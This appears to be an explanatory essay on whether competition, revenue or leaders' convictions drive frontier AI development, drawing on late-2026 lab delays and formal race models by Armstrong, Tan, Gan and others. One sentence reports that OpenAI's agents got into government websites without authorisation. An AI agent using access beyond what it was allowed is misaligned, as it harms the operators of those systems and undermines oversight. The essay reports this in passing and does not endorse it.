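# Competition, commercial incentives and elite preferences as drivers of AI development

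## What does it mean to say that something drives AI development?

A few companies, known as frontier labs, spend heavily to train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Observers disagree about what drives these companies' decisions. Some point to competition between firms and between states, others to revenue and investment, or to the convictions of the founders, researchers and funders who lead the field. The answer affects which efforts to slow AI development could work. If rivalry sets the pace, a limit that binds every competitor at once could slow the field, but one company's promise could not. If a few founders set the pace, persuading them might be enough.

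Events in November 2026 fit all of these accounts about equally well. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down and announced that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Earlier that month, Google had released three models in nine days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and OpenAI had released two in the same period. Someone who thinks rivalry drives development could point out that the other labs kept releasing models. Someone who thinks commercial incentives drive it could point out that Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, and that its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over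 safety concerns*. Someone who thinks leaders drive it could point to a chief executive delaying his company's next model because he thinks it right.

The case is also less clear-cut than the headlines suggested. Anthropic had released two models of its own on 9 November. It delayed the start of training for a model that customers would not have seen for some time, whereas Google was releasing models it had already trained. Two months earlier, OpenAI had been the company that delayed. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, contrasted the two decisions. A day later OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1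 Sol, according to its own list of releases. A fixed difference in temperament between OpenAI and Anthropic cannot explain both delays.

### Pace, direction and care

The trajectory of AI development has three parts. Pace is how quickly capabilities grow. Direction is the kind of system companies build, such as a chat assistant, an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, or a tool for one branch of science. Care is the amount of testing, security and restraint that goes into the work.

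A force can change one of these without changing the others. Anthropic's delay had a small effect on pace and a larger one on care, since the company was moving well over 100 people into security, monitoring and alignment (the work of making a model's behaviour fit what people intend). Smaller-scale research continued, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and nothing in the announcement suggested that the delay would lead to a different kind of model. OpenAI took more care with its November release without delaying it. The company classed its two GPT-6.2 models at the "Critical" level of its own cybersecurity scale but still released them, with tighter safeguards that also block some legitimate security research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026).

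Counting releases is a poor way to measure the pace of AI development. On 18 November, Google announced Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, a post by its executive Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026). Google positioned Neon between a model for the hardest projects and one for quick everyday work, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis judged its gain over the larger model small, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Much of this release activity filled out Google's range of models at different prices.

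A better measure came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as WPXI reported. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. If they are right, part of the pace now comes from the tools and might persist for a while even if rivalry, commercial incentives or ambition weakened.

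### What a frontier lab does

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the model an enormous quantity of text in small fragments. The model predicts each next fragment, and the software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this across trillions of fragments takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Pretraining is the most expensive and slowest stage of building a model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers then test the model for safety, add safeguards and release it, after which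 every answer to a customer uses more computing.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. A lab needs computing to serve customers as well as to train models, so these contracts don't show what a single model costs. But spending on this scale explains some features of the industry. Few firms can pay, so each lab has only a handful of rivals and watches them closely. Investors have a say because someone has to commit the money years before the product exists. Decisions also take a long time to produce visible results, so a release in November mostly reflects choices that a company made many months before.

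### Rivals, revenue and conviction

The structural explanation starts with rivalry. Each lab expects to lose customers, staff and investors if it slows down alone, so it keeps up, which gives the others the same reason to hurry. This can happen even if nobody involved wants the speed. Such a rivalry becomes a race when being first, or at least not being last, is worth enough to change how much risk a competitor accepts. Two competing bakeries, for example, are racing in this sense only once one of them starts skipping fire inspections.

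Some of what the labs tell investors and the public suggests that rivalry drives them. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is a real share of any lead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. However, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler 2026) notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are content for others to lead, which suggests that rivalry does not force every company to race. They are weaker counterexamples than they appear, because, as Siegler adds, both companies are large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and both still seem to have teams trying to build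 frontier models.

According to the incentive explanation, firms build what is profitable, and they would do so even without rivals. The structural explanation instead appeals to competition. The two are easy to confuse because firms so often compete for revenue, but either can apply without the other. A monopolist with eager customers still has a reason to build a stronger model, and a government laboratory can be in a race even if it has no customers.

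OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of the company's business customers, reports that between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. Use also tended to grow faster in departments where a new model had improved more on a test of professional tasks, though the correlation across 19 departments was a modest 0.34. OpenAI was studying its own product, and the growth followed the releases. The figures therefore show that businesses adopt stronger models once they exist, but not that demand caused those models to be developed. Demand's effect on the direction of development is easier to see. OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra partly on its presentations, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, finance and accounting, which offices pay for.

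Profit affects care differently, because a lab pays for its own testing while much of the harm that testing prevents would fall on other people. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got into government websites without authorisation, and the agencies that ran those sites had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested its agents. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, remarked in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outrun safety.

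Another driver is agency, meaning that leaders build what they believe in. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research, and that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it. He describes one way such choices spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving Anthropic's founders largely in charge for as long as enough of them stay, which would let their beliefs influence what the company does.

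Treating elite preferences as a separate driver overlooks how people come to be in charge. Someone who concludes that nobody should build frontier AI will not run a frontier lab for long, so the convictions of lab leaders may simply be the ones that competition and commercial incentives select for.

Few people hold only one of these explanations. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blamed commercial incentives for making the risks more acute, worried about authoritarian powers, and offered his own company's prudence as part of the answer. In the later essay he concedes that a company does most to raise others' standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a lab racing ahead to set standards induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability)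 as well as towards the standards, which is a bad bargain if the standards are still inadequate. The disagreement is partly a factual one about whether rivals copy a leading lab's caution as readily as its speed.

### Technological determinism and its critics

Technological determinism, an older theory, implies that all three explanations are superficial. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* divides the theory into two claims: that technology develops along a predictable path that culture and politics cannot alter, and that technology then organises society in ways that further its own development. The first claim matters most for AI. If it is true, changing the founders, the funding or the number of firms would change little about AI beyond who makes the products.

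Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as an accusation, but in 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that it contains a defensible idea and proposed a mechanism. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves around them. Some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that choose otherwise fall behind, and then they copy the winners, come under their power, or lose most of their influence. Over time, societies that adopted the powerful technology come to predominate, whether or not anyone in them liked it. Japan, for example, rushed to industrialise after American warships forced open its ports in the 1850s. It could have refused railways and modern artillery, but probably not for long, and not while keeping its independence.

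The mechanism resembles natural selection. Dafoe allowed that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales, because competition narrows the options across centuries and many societies but leaves people plenty of room to choose within one country and one decade. Applied to AI, this makes it plausible that somebody would build very capable systems sooner or later. It gives almost no guidance on whether that happens in 2027 or 2037, and those ten years may be all the time that safety researchers get. Competition also favours safeguards that protect the adopter, but gives no advantage to a developer who adopts one that mainly protects outsiders. So the argument, if it is sound, gives little reason to expect that AI will be developed carefully.

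Selection is also harder to apply to labs than to societies. It requires that some competitors lose, which takes time. There are few frontier labs, and their leaders can react within weeks to what they expect rivals to do. Competition therefore affects them mostly through fear of losing, and that fear can be mistaken.

The rival view is that society shapes technology. In an example from EBSCO's *Technological determinism*, companies develop new drugs because people want treatments, and the drugs don't cause the illnesses. The example is persuasive about the direction of causation, but it is an imperfect analogy for AI because patients wanted cures before chemists found them, while few office workers in 2015 were asking for a language model.

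The belief that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Dotson (2015) examined how people come to regard certain technologies as unavoidable, and applied the question to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need approval in advance. If every lab believes that the others will build a system regardless, each has a reason to build it, and the belief comes true. Amodei's statement that stopping AI development is "infeasible" is a forecast about other people's conduct, and it may influence what those people do. A related essay, Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, examines which public warnings lead to concerted action and which go unheeded, using examples such as a 2025 video by the American senator Bernie Sanders on AI and the working class.

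### The counterfactual test

To say that a force drives AI development is to claim that companies would have built different things, or built them at different times, if that force had been weaker. Such a claim has to name the part of the trajectory that would differ and give some idea of how much. For example, one could claim that with half as many frontier labs, models of today's ability would have arrived two years later, with about the same safeguards. Evidence could count against that claim, whereas "competition drives AI" is too vague to be wrong.

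The test is known to miss some causes. If rivalry alone would have been enough to produce a certain model by a certain date, and the prospect of revenue alone would have been enough too, then removing either one would not have delayed the model. Neither force then appears to be a driver, although together they produced it. The test should therefore cover weakening forces together as well as separately, because a force that makes no difference when removed alone may still be a driver.

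Claims about what drives AI development are hard to check mainly because nobody can rerun history. Amodei's case for Anthropic, for example, rests on total risk being lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Checking this would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without a third strong rival, and which safeguards they would have adopted without Anthropic's example. Perhaps they would have been slower but also more careless, in which case the net effect on risk would be unclear even to someone who had all the facts.

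A company's stated reason for an action is weak evidence of what caused it, because one action usually fits several motives. When the leading labs held models back in the summer of 2026, Siegler listed four possible explanations: they were shutting out smaller competitors, limiting spending before selling shares to the public, short of computing capacity, or afraid of what they had seen. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month. According to Tech Trenches, the company put the delay among the risk factors, where it also warned investors that safety measures could make it lose ground to competitors. Five weeks later the delay was presented as an example of responsible leadership. The two descriptions are compatible, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so there probably was a delay. But nobody outside the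 company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

The market's reaction is also hard to interpret. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose about 7% at the opening on 30 November. The rise may not mean that investors were rewarding caution, because any investor who had read the prospectus already knew of a delay. The index provider MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which obliged funds that track them to buy.

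A reason can also be sincere and still make no difference. Amodei may be sincere about safety, but a chip shortage might have forced the same six-week wait on a chief executive who did not care about it. A company's conduct is better evidence of its motives when it requires a sacrifice and runs against the company's other interests. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 is therefore stronger evidence than a six-week wait, since Amodei estimates that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also quotes him describing the more recent holds as "costly delays", though both assessments are the company's own.

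## Why would competing firms take risks that all of them would rather avoid?

Suppose two firms are building the same powerful AI system. The firm that finishes first earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Each can work carefully or fast. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. Each firm's expected earnings are then 95% of 50, or 47.5. If only one works fast, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 20%. The fast firm then expects 64 and the careful one 16. If both work fast, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is 35%, so each expects 32.5.

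Each firm expects to earn more by working fast, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival it expects 64 instead of 47.5, and against a fast one 32.5 instead of 16. Both firms therefore work fast and expect 32.5 each, although both would expect 47.5 if they were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when both firms understand the danger, since the figures already account for it. When one firm speeds up and the other stays careful, their combined expected earnings fall from 95 to 80, but the fast firm gains 16.5 because its rival loses 31.5.

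The result changes if the loser keeps more. Suppose the loser keeps 60, perhaps because customers still buy the second-best system. The table shows what one firm can expect from each choice.

| The firm's choice | Loser gets 0, rival careful | Loser gets 0, rival fast | Loser keeps 60, rival careful | Loser keeps 60, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 | 16 | 76 | 54.4 |
| Fast | 64 | 32.5 | 73.6 | 52 |

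Caution is now the better choice whatever the rival does, which becomes true once the loser keeps a little over 52. Requiring the winner to give 35 of its 100 to the loser would also be enough, without increasing the prize.

The numbers in this example are invented, so it shows only that self-interest can produce a race. Whether AI labs are in one depends on how much second place is worth, how much time a lab saves by cutting corners, and how much danger that adds. Economists and AI researchers have built more general models to work out what happens when these factors vary.

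### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, representing its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete ones). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. So a team with a capability of 1.4 that takes every precaution scores 0.4, and loses to a team with a capability of 1 that takes half of them and scores 0.5. The winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

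How much safety the teams give up depends partly on a parameter called enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. In the two-firm example, enmity is 1 when the loser gets nothing and 0.4 when the loser keeps 60.

Safety also depends on how much capabilities vary. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When µ is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on who skips precautions, and the teams end up taking none.

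Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. Each team therefore keeps cutting until the expected gain per unit of safety, se/µ, equals the expected loss, 1/n. This gives a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. At that point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Real teams could get there gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others, which is what people usually mean by a race to the bottom.

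Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, because only a gamble gives them a chance. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity. At that level, a runner-up that tried to undercut it would need such low safety that it would do no better than by letting the leader win. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes large risks to protect it. Setting µ at 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

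| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Three teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Three teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 23% | 32% |

More information increases the risk because a team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose for the average case. With more information, weak teams learn that they need to gamble, or the leader learns that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that AI researchers in 2013 had almost no such information, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Today's labs are closer to knowing one another's positions because they publish test scores with each release. Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart also implies the kind of narrow lead that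 is dangerous in the model.

Adding teams usually raises the danger, but when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, more teams can make the outcome safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

The model implies that a leader will be safer if its lead is longer or if losing hurts less. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) reached the first conclusion with a different model, in which a large enough subsidy to a single firm lets it win the race and still spend heavily on safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) pursued the second by adding a pledge to the original model, under which the winner gives part of an enormous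 profit to good causes. If every firm pledged half the prize to causes that it valued 60% as much as money it kept, the winner would choose a safety level 1.6 times as high, up to the maximum. They acknowledged that a firm with such a prize might be powerful enough to break its promise.

### More rivals, and a prize not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

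If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests one reason. A firm benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals, so it has less to gain from being careful.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which catastrophe becomes so likely that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. The firms race anyway. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt a company just as badly if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could be why some executives warn the public about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may call for industry-wide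 rules out of self-interest rather than public spirit, since a rule that binds everyone also frees each firm from the pressure to keep up. The two labs that called for limits in autumn 2026 could have had either motive.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make development safer, because the firms have enough to spend on both speed and safety, but if there are more, it increases the danger.

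In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), published a year earlier, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Each player in the model decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of winning, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the chance of catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would be fairly safe. Two rivals are the worst case, and each additional rival makes the players less reckless, provided that the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. With many rivals, loosening restrictions slightly is unlikely to change who wins, but the player who does it still faces all of the extra danger.

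The papers contradict each other largely because they model the danger differently. Polborn's earlier paper assumes that it depends only on the most reckless developer, while the 2026 paper assumes that it depends on how the industry divides its resources between speed and safety. Nobody has measured which assumption describes AI better. If the main danger is one lab releasing one badly made system, the earlier paper fits better, and the case for having fewer labs is weaker than the newer paper suggests.

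### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the prospect of a terrible disaster would not frighten competitors into stopping if they would all suffer equally. Tan models two states, such as the United States and China, but the reasoning could apply to two companies.

Suppose two firms could each deploy a powerful AI, and deploying it costs 10. There is a 50% chance that the system is safe, in which case the firm that deployed it gains its full value of 50 and the other gets nothing. There is also a 50% chance of a disaster in which each firm loses 100. A firm that deploys can expect 25 from success, minus 50 for the danger, minus the cost of 10, which comes to −35. A firm that lets its rival deploy can expect −50. Both results are bad, but deploying is better. The expected loss of 50 from a disaster is the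 same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

In this example, each side prefers to deploy first if the system is worth more than 20, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the system is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because a player there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the loss from the disaster is 200 instead of 100, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper limit rises to 220. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which both sides race to deploy.

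Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so the damage from a nuclear war weighs only against attacking, and the worse the war would be, the less attractive an attack becomes. In the AI race he describes, holding back does not offer that protection.

His result depends on each side comparing deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, with the same chance of disaster either way. He leaves out the option in which nobody deploys. The two-firm example at the start of this section includes it, because a firm that chooses speed there adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster whatever the rival does. If a disaster cost each firm more than 110 on top of the lost prize, both would choose to be careful. A large shared loss does deter firms when their own restraint makes the loss less likely.

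Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that reached a similar conclusion, that restraint by both sides can be stable once the cost of a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise found that high risk rules out endless racing between two firms. Tan replies that the RAND study describes the situation before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already accelerating and will continue. If that is right, a lab's restraint only changes who causes the disaster. Events in autumn 2026 are some evidence against Tan's model as a description of companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back while their rivals could see them doing it. However, a lab that wrongly believes its rival will keep accelerating could still act as Tan predicts.

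For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller accident would slow the race, because it would change beliefs about the disaster but not the reward for winning. He suggests changing the payoffs instead. A penalty that falls only on the side that deploys an uncertified system would not cancel out, as the shared loss from a disaster does. To match what would be best for both sides together, however, the penalty would have to be twice each side's loss from the disaster, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much as collateral against human extinction. Sharing the prize would instead reduce the reward for winning. With the numbers above, the side that came second would need to receive about 45% of the system's value.

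### Separating the prize from the shared danger

In these models, firms hurry both because they want to win the prize and because they ignore the harm their speed does to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much each reason contributes. Gan also gives results in months and percentages, though most of the inputs are assumptions.

The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing capacity between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and each lab chooses how to split the rest. More capability research shortens the period, which leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe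 if none has happened yet. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

The figures for an unrestrained race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and calculates how strong the competition for the prize must be to make them choose that.

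He asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. If the three labs acted as one, they would accept the delay for a 0.25% reduction in the total hazard, but a lab acting alone would require 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience and 0.5 from the lab ignoring what the other two would lose in a catastrophe. The remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize, because each month gained improves the lab's odds of beating the others.

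| Scenario | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets every lab's research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
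| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A common rule that limits every lab at once almost stops capability research. The labs still reach the end because Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which makes it almost 3,000 times larger after 69 months.

Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap between the race and the common rule, averaged over both orders of calculation. Making the prize independent of speed first would close 91% of the gap. If the labs instead first counted all of the danger that their speed creates, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, which closes 61% of the gap and leaves 39% for the prize. The 91% and 61% add up to more than 100% because competition for the prize and the labs' failure to count all of the danger strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if the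 prize were three times as attractive.

Gan acknowledges that the model's calibration also largely determines this share. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, which means the prize accounts for whatever impatience and ignored danger can't explain. An investor's deadline or a founder's belief that AI should arrive soon would also push a lab forward, but the model would count that push as competition for the prize.

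In the main version of his model, more labs make the race worse, as the table shows. Going from three labs to four raises research from 50% to the highest level the model allows. In another version, where each additional lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as rivals join, but the total danger still rises in every case he calculated.

Publishing every discovery immediately would have the same effect as the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain from moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so a lab would have to weigh all the danger its work created. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. Their publications also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

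One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two only slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that rivals would respond to a company that convincingly committed to moving slowly. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is relative to what a losing lab keeps, and if the prize is small enough, rivals would speed up after a modest cut. Anthropic's six-week delay was much smaller than the near-halt in this calculation.

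Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, if audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the chance of catastrophe would drop only to 53.6%, because labs would offset part of the benefit by racing harder. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

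The result depends heavily on the choice of 75%. When Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule reduced that chance to 3.8%. The share of the gap due to the prize, averaged over both orders, fell to 44%, so the danger that labs ignore became the larger cause.

The model cannot be fitted if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no strength of competition then leads the labs to settle on 50% research. A short period concentrates the danger in a few months, so rushing reduces the time spent exposed, and a lab would do better either to go as fast as possible or to nearly stop. When Gan kept the strength of competition fixed, labs facing a 9-month or 12-month period raced at the maximum, so the model still predicts a race in those cases, though not the 50% research it was built to match.

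It also fails to fit when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and ignored danger would then push labs past 50% even without the prize. This is a more serious problem, since Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. He reasonably replies that a full-speed race should be more dangerous than AI development in general. But if even a full-speed race carries only a 10% risk, his results don't show how much the prize matters.

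### What the models take for granted

All of these models make finishing first worth much more than finishing second. Gan's assumption is relatively mild, since a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%. Even so, halving the strength of the competition lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%.

The market in 2026 looked more like the version of the two-firm example in which the loser keeps 60. Anthropic earned billions of dollars while OpenAI and Google sold competing models. The labs may still expect a decisive prize later. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a large one, and Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company expects something like this. Labs act on the prize they expect, so a mistaken belief that the winner will take everything could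 cause a race as easily as a correct one.

The models also assume that developing AI safely takes longer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests meant to reveal when a system has become too dangerous to develop further, and these tests are of little use to a lab under too much competitive pressure to stop.

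*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. For example, a model that deletes a customer's files is a bad product. The paper also finds that labs neglect research into rare catastrophes, a risk customers don't notice until one happens. The race models therefore fit rare catastrophes better than ordinary failures.

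The models can also include customers. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms share the market according to their speed, but a firm that ignores safety may be found out, and then nobody buys its product. If the two-firm example included this risk, a chance of exposure just over one in four would be enough to make a firm choose caution when its rival is careful.

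Many of the models also have each firm choose only once, without seeing how the others respond, whereas labs compete over repeated releases. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a laboratory game based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move. A lab that expects rivals to copy its shortcuts has a reason to avoid them, which single-choice models leave out. But copying can also make rivals reckless, as each responds to the other's shortcuts.

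The models mostly assume that firms care only about winning and surviving, but two of them suggest that a firm with a conscience would not make things safer. In Polborn's earlier paper, players who care about different things still end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. Since the loosest restrictions determine the danger for everyone, a more cautious player would reduce its own chances of winning without making anyone safer.

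In Tan's model, concern about safety can even speed up the race. Suppose one side thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, and a disaster would still cost it 100. Deploying first then seems to prevent an expected loss of 10, which equals the cost of deployment. The side would be willing to deploy even a system with no value to stop its rival from going first, and this reason grows stronger the worse it believes the disaster would be. Tan thinks Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all justified their companies in roughly this way. All three can act on this reasoning, although at most one can be right that his own lab is the safest.

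## Do people and firms take more risk when they compete?

The race models assume that competitors will accept more danger to avoid losing. Researchers have looked for this behaviour outside AI companies, in a laboratory game and among scientists, garages, hospitals and carmakers. They found that competition made scientists hurry and garages cheat, but that it was also associated with fewer deaths in English hospitals and, where buyers cared about the environment, with more inventions for clean cars.

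### Racing to finish first

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe a game they designed to resemble a race between two AI companies. They paired strangers online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

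Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points. Depending on the group, a winner who had always played unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback. Playing unsafe half the time halved that chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions, meaning that they recorded them publicly before collecting any data so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected players to be more careful in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and they expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They analysed 241 players from these two groups, in 123 pairs, and both groups chose unsafe development on about 56% of moves. At that rate, a winner had a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% group and a one-in-two chance in the 90% group.

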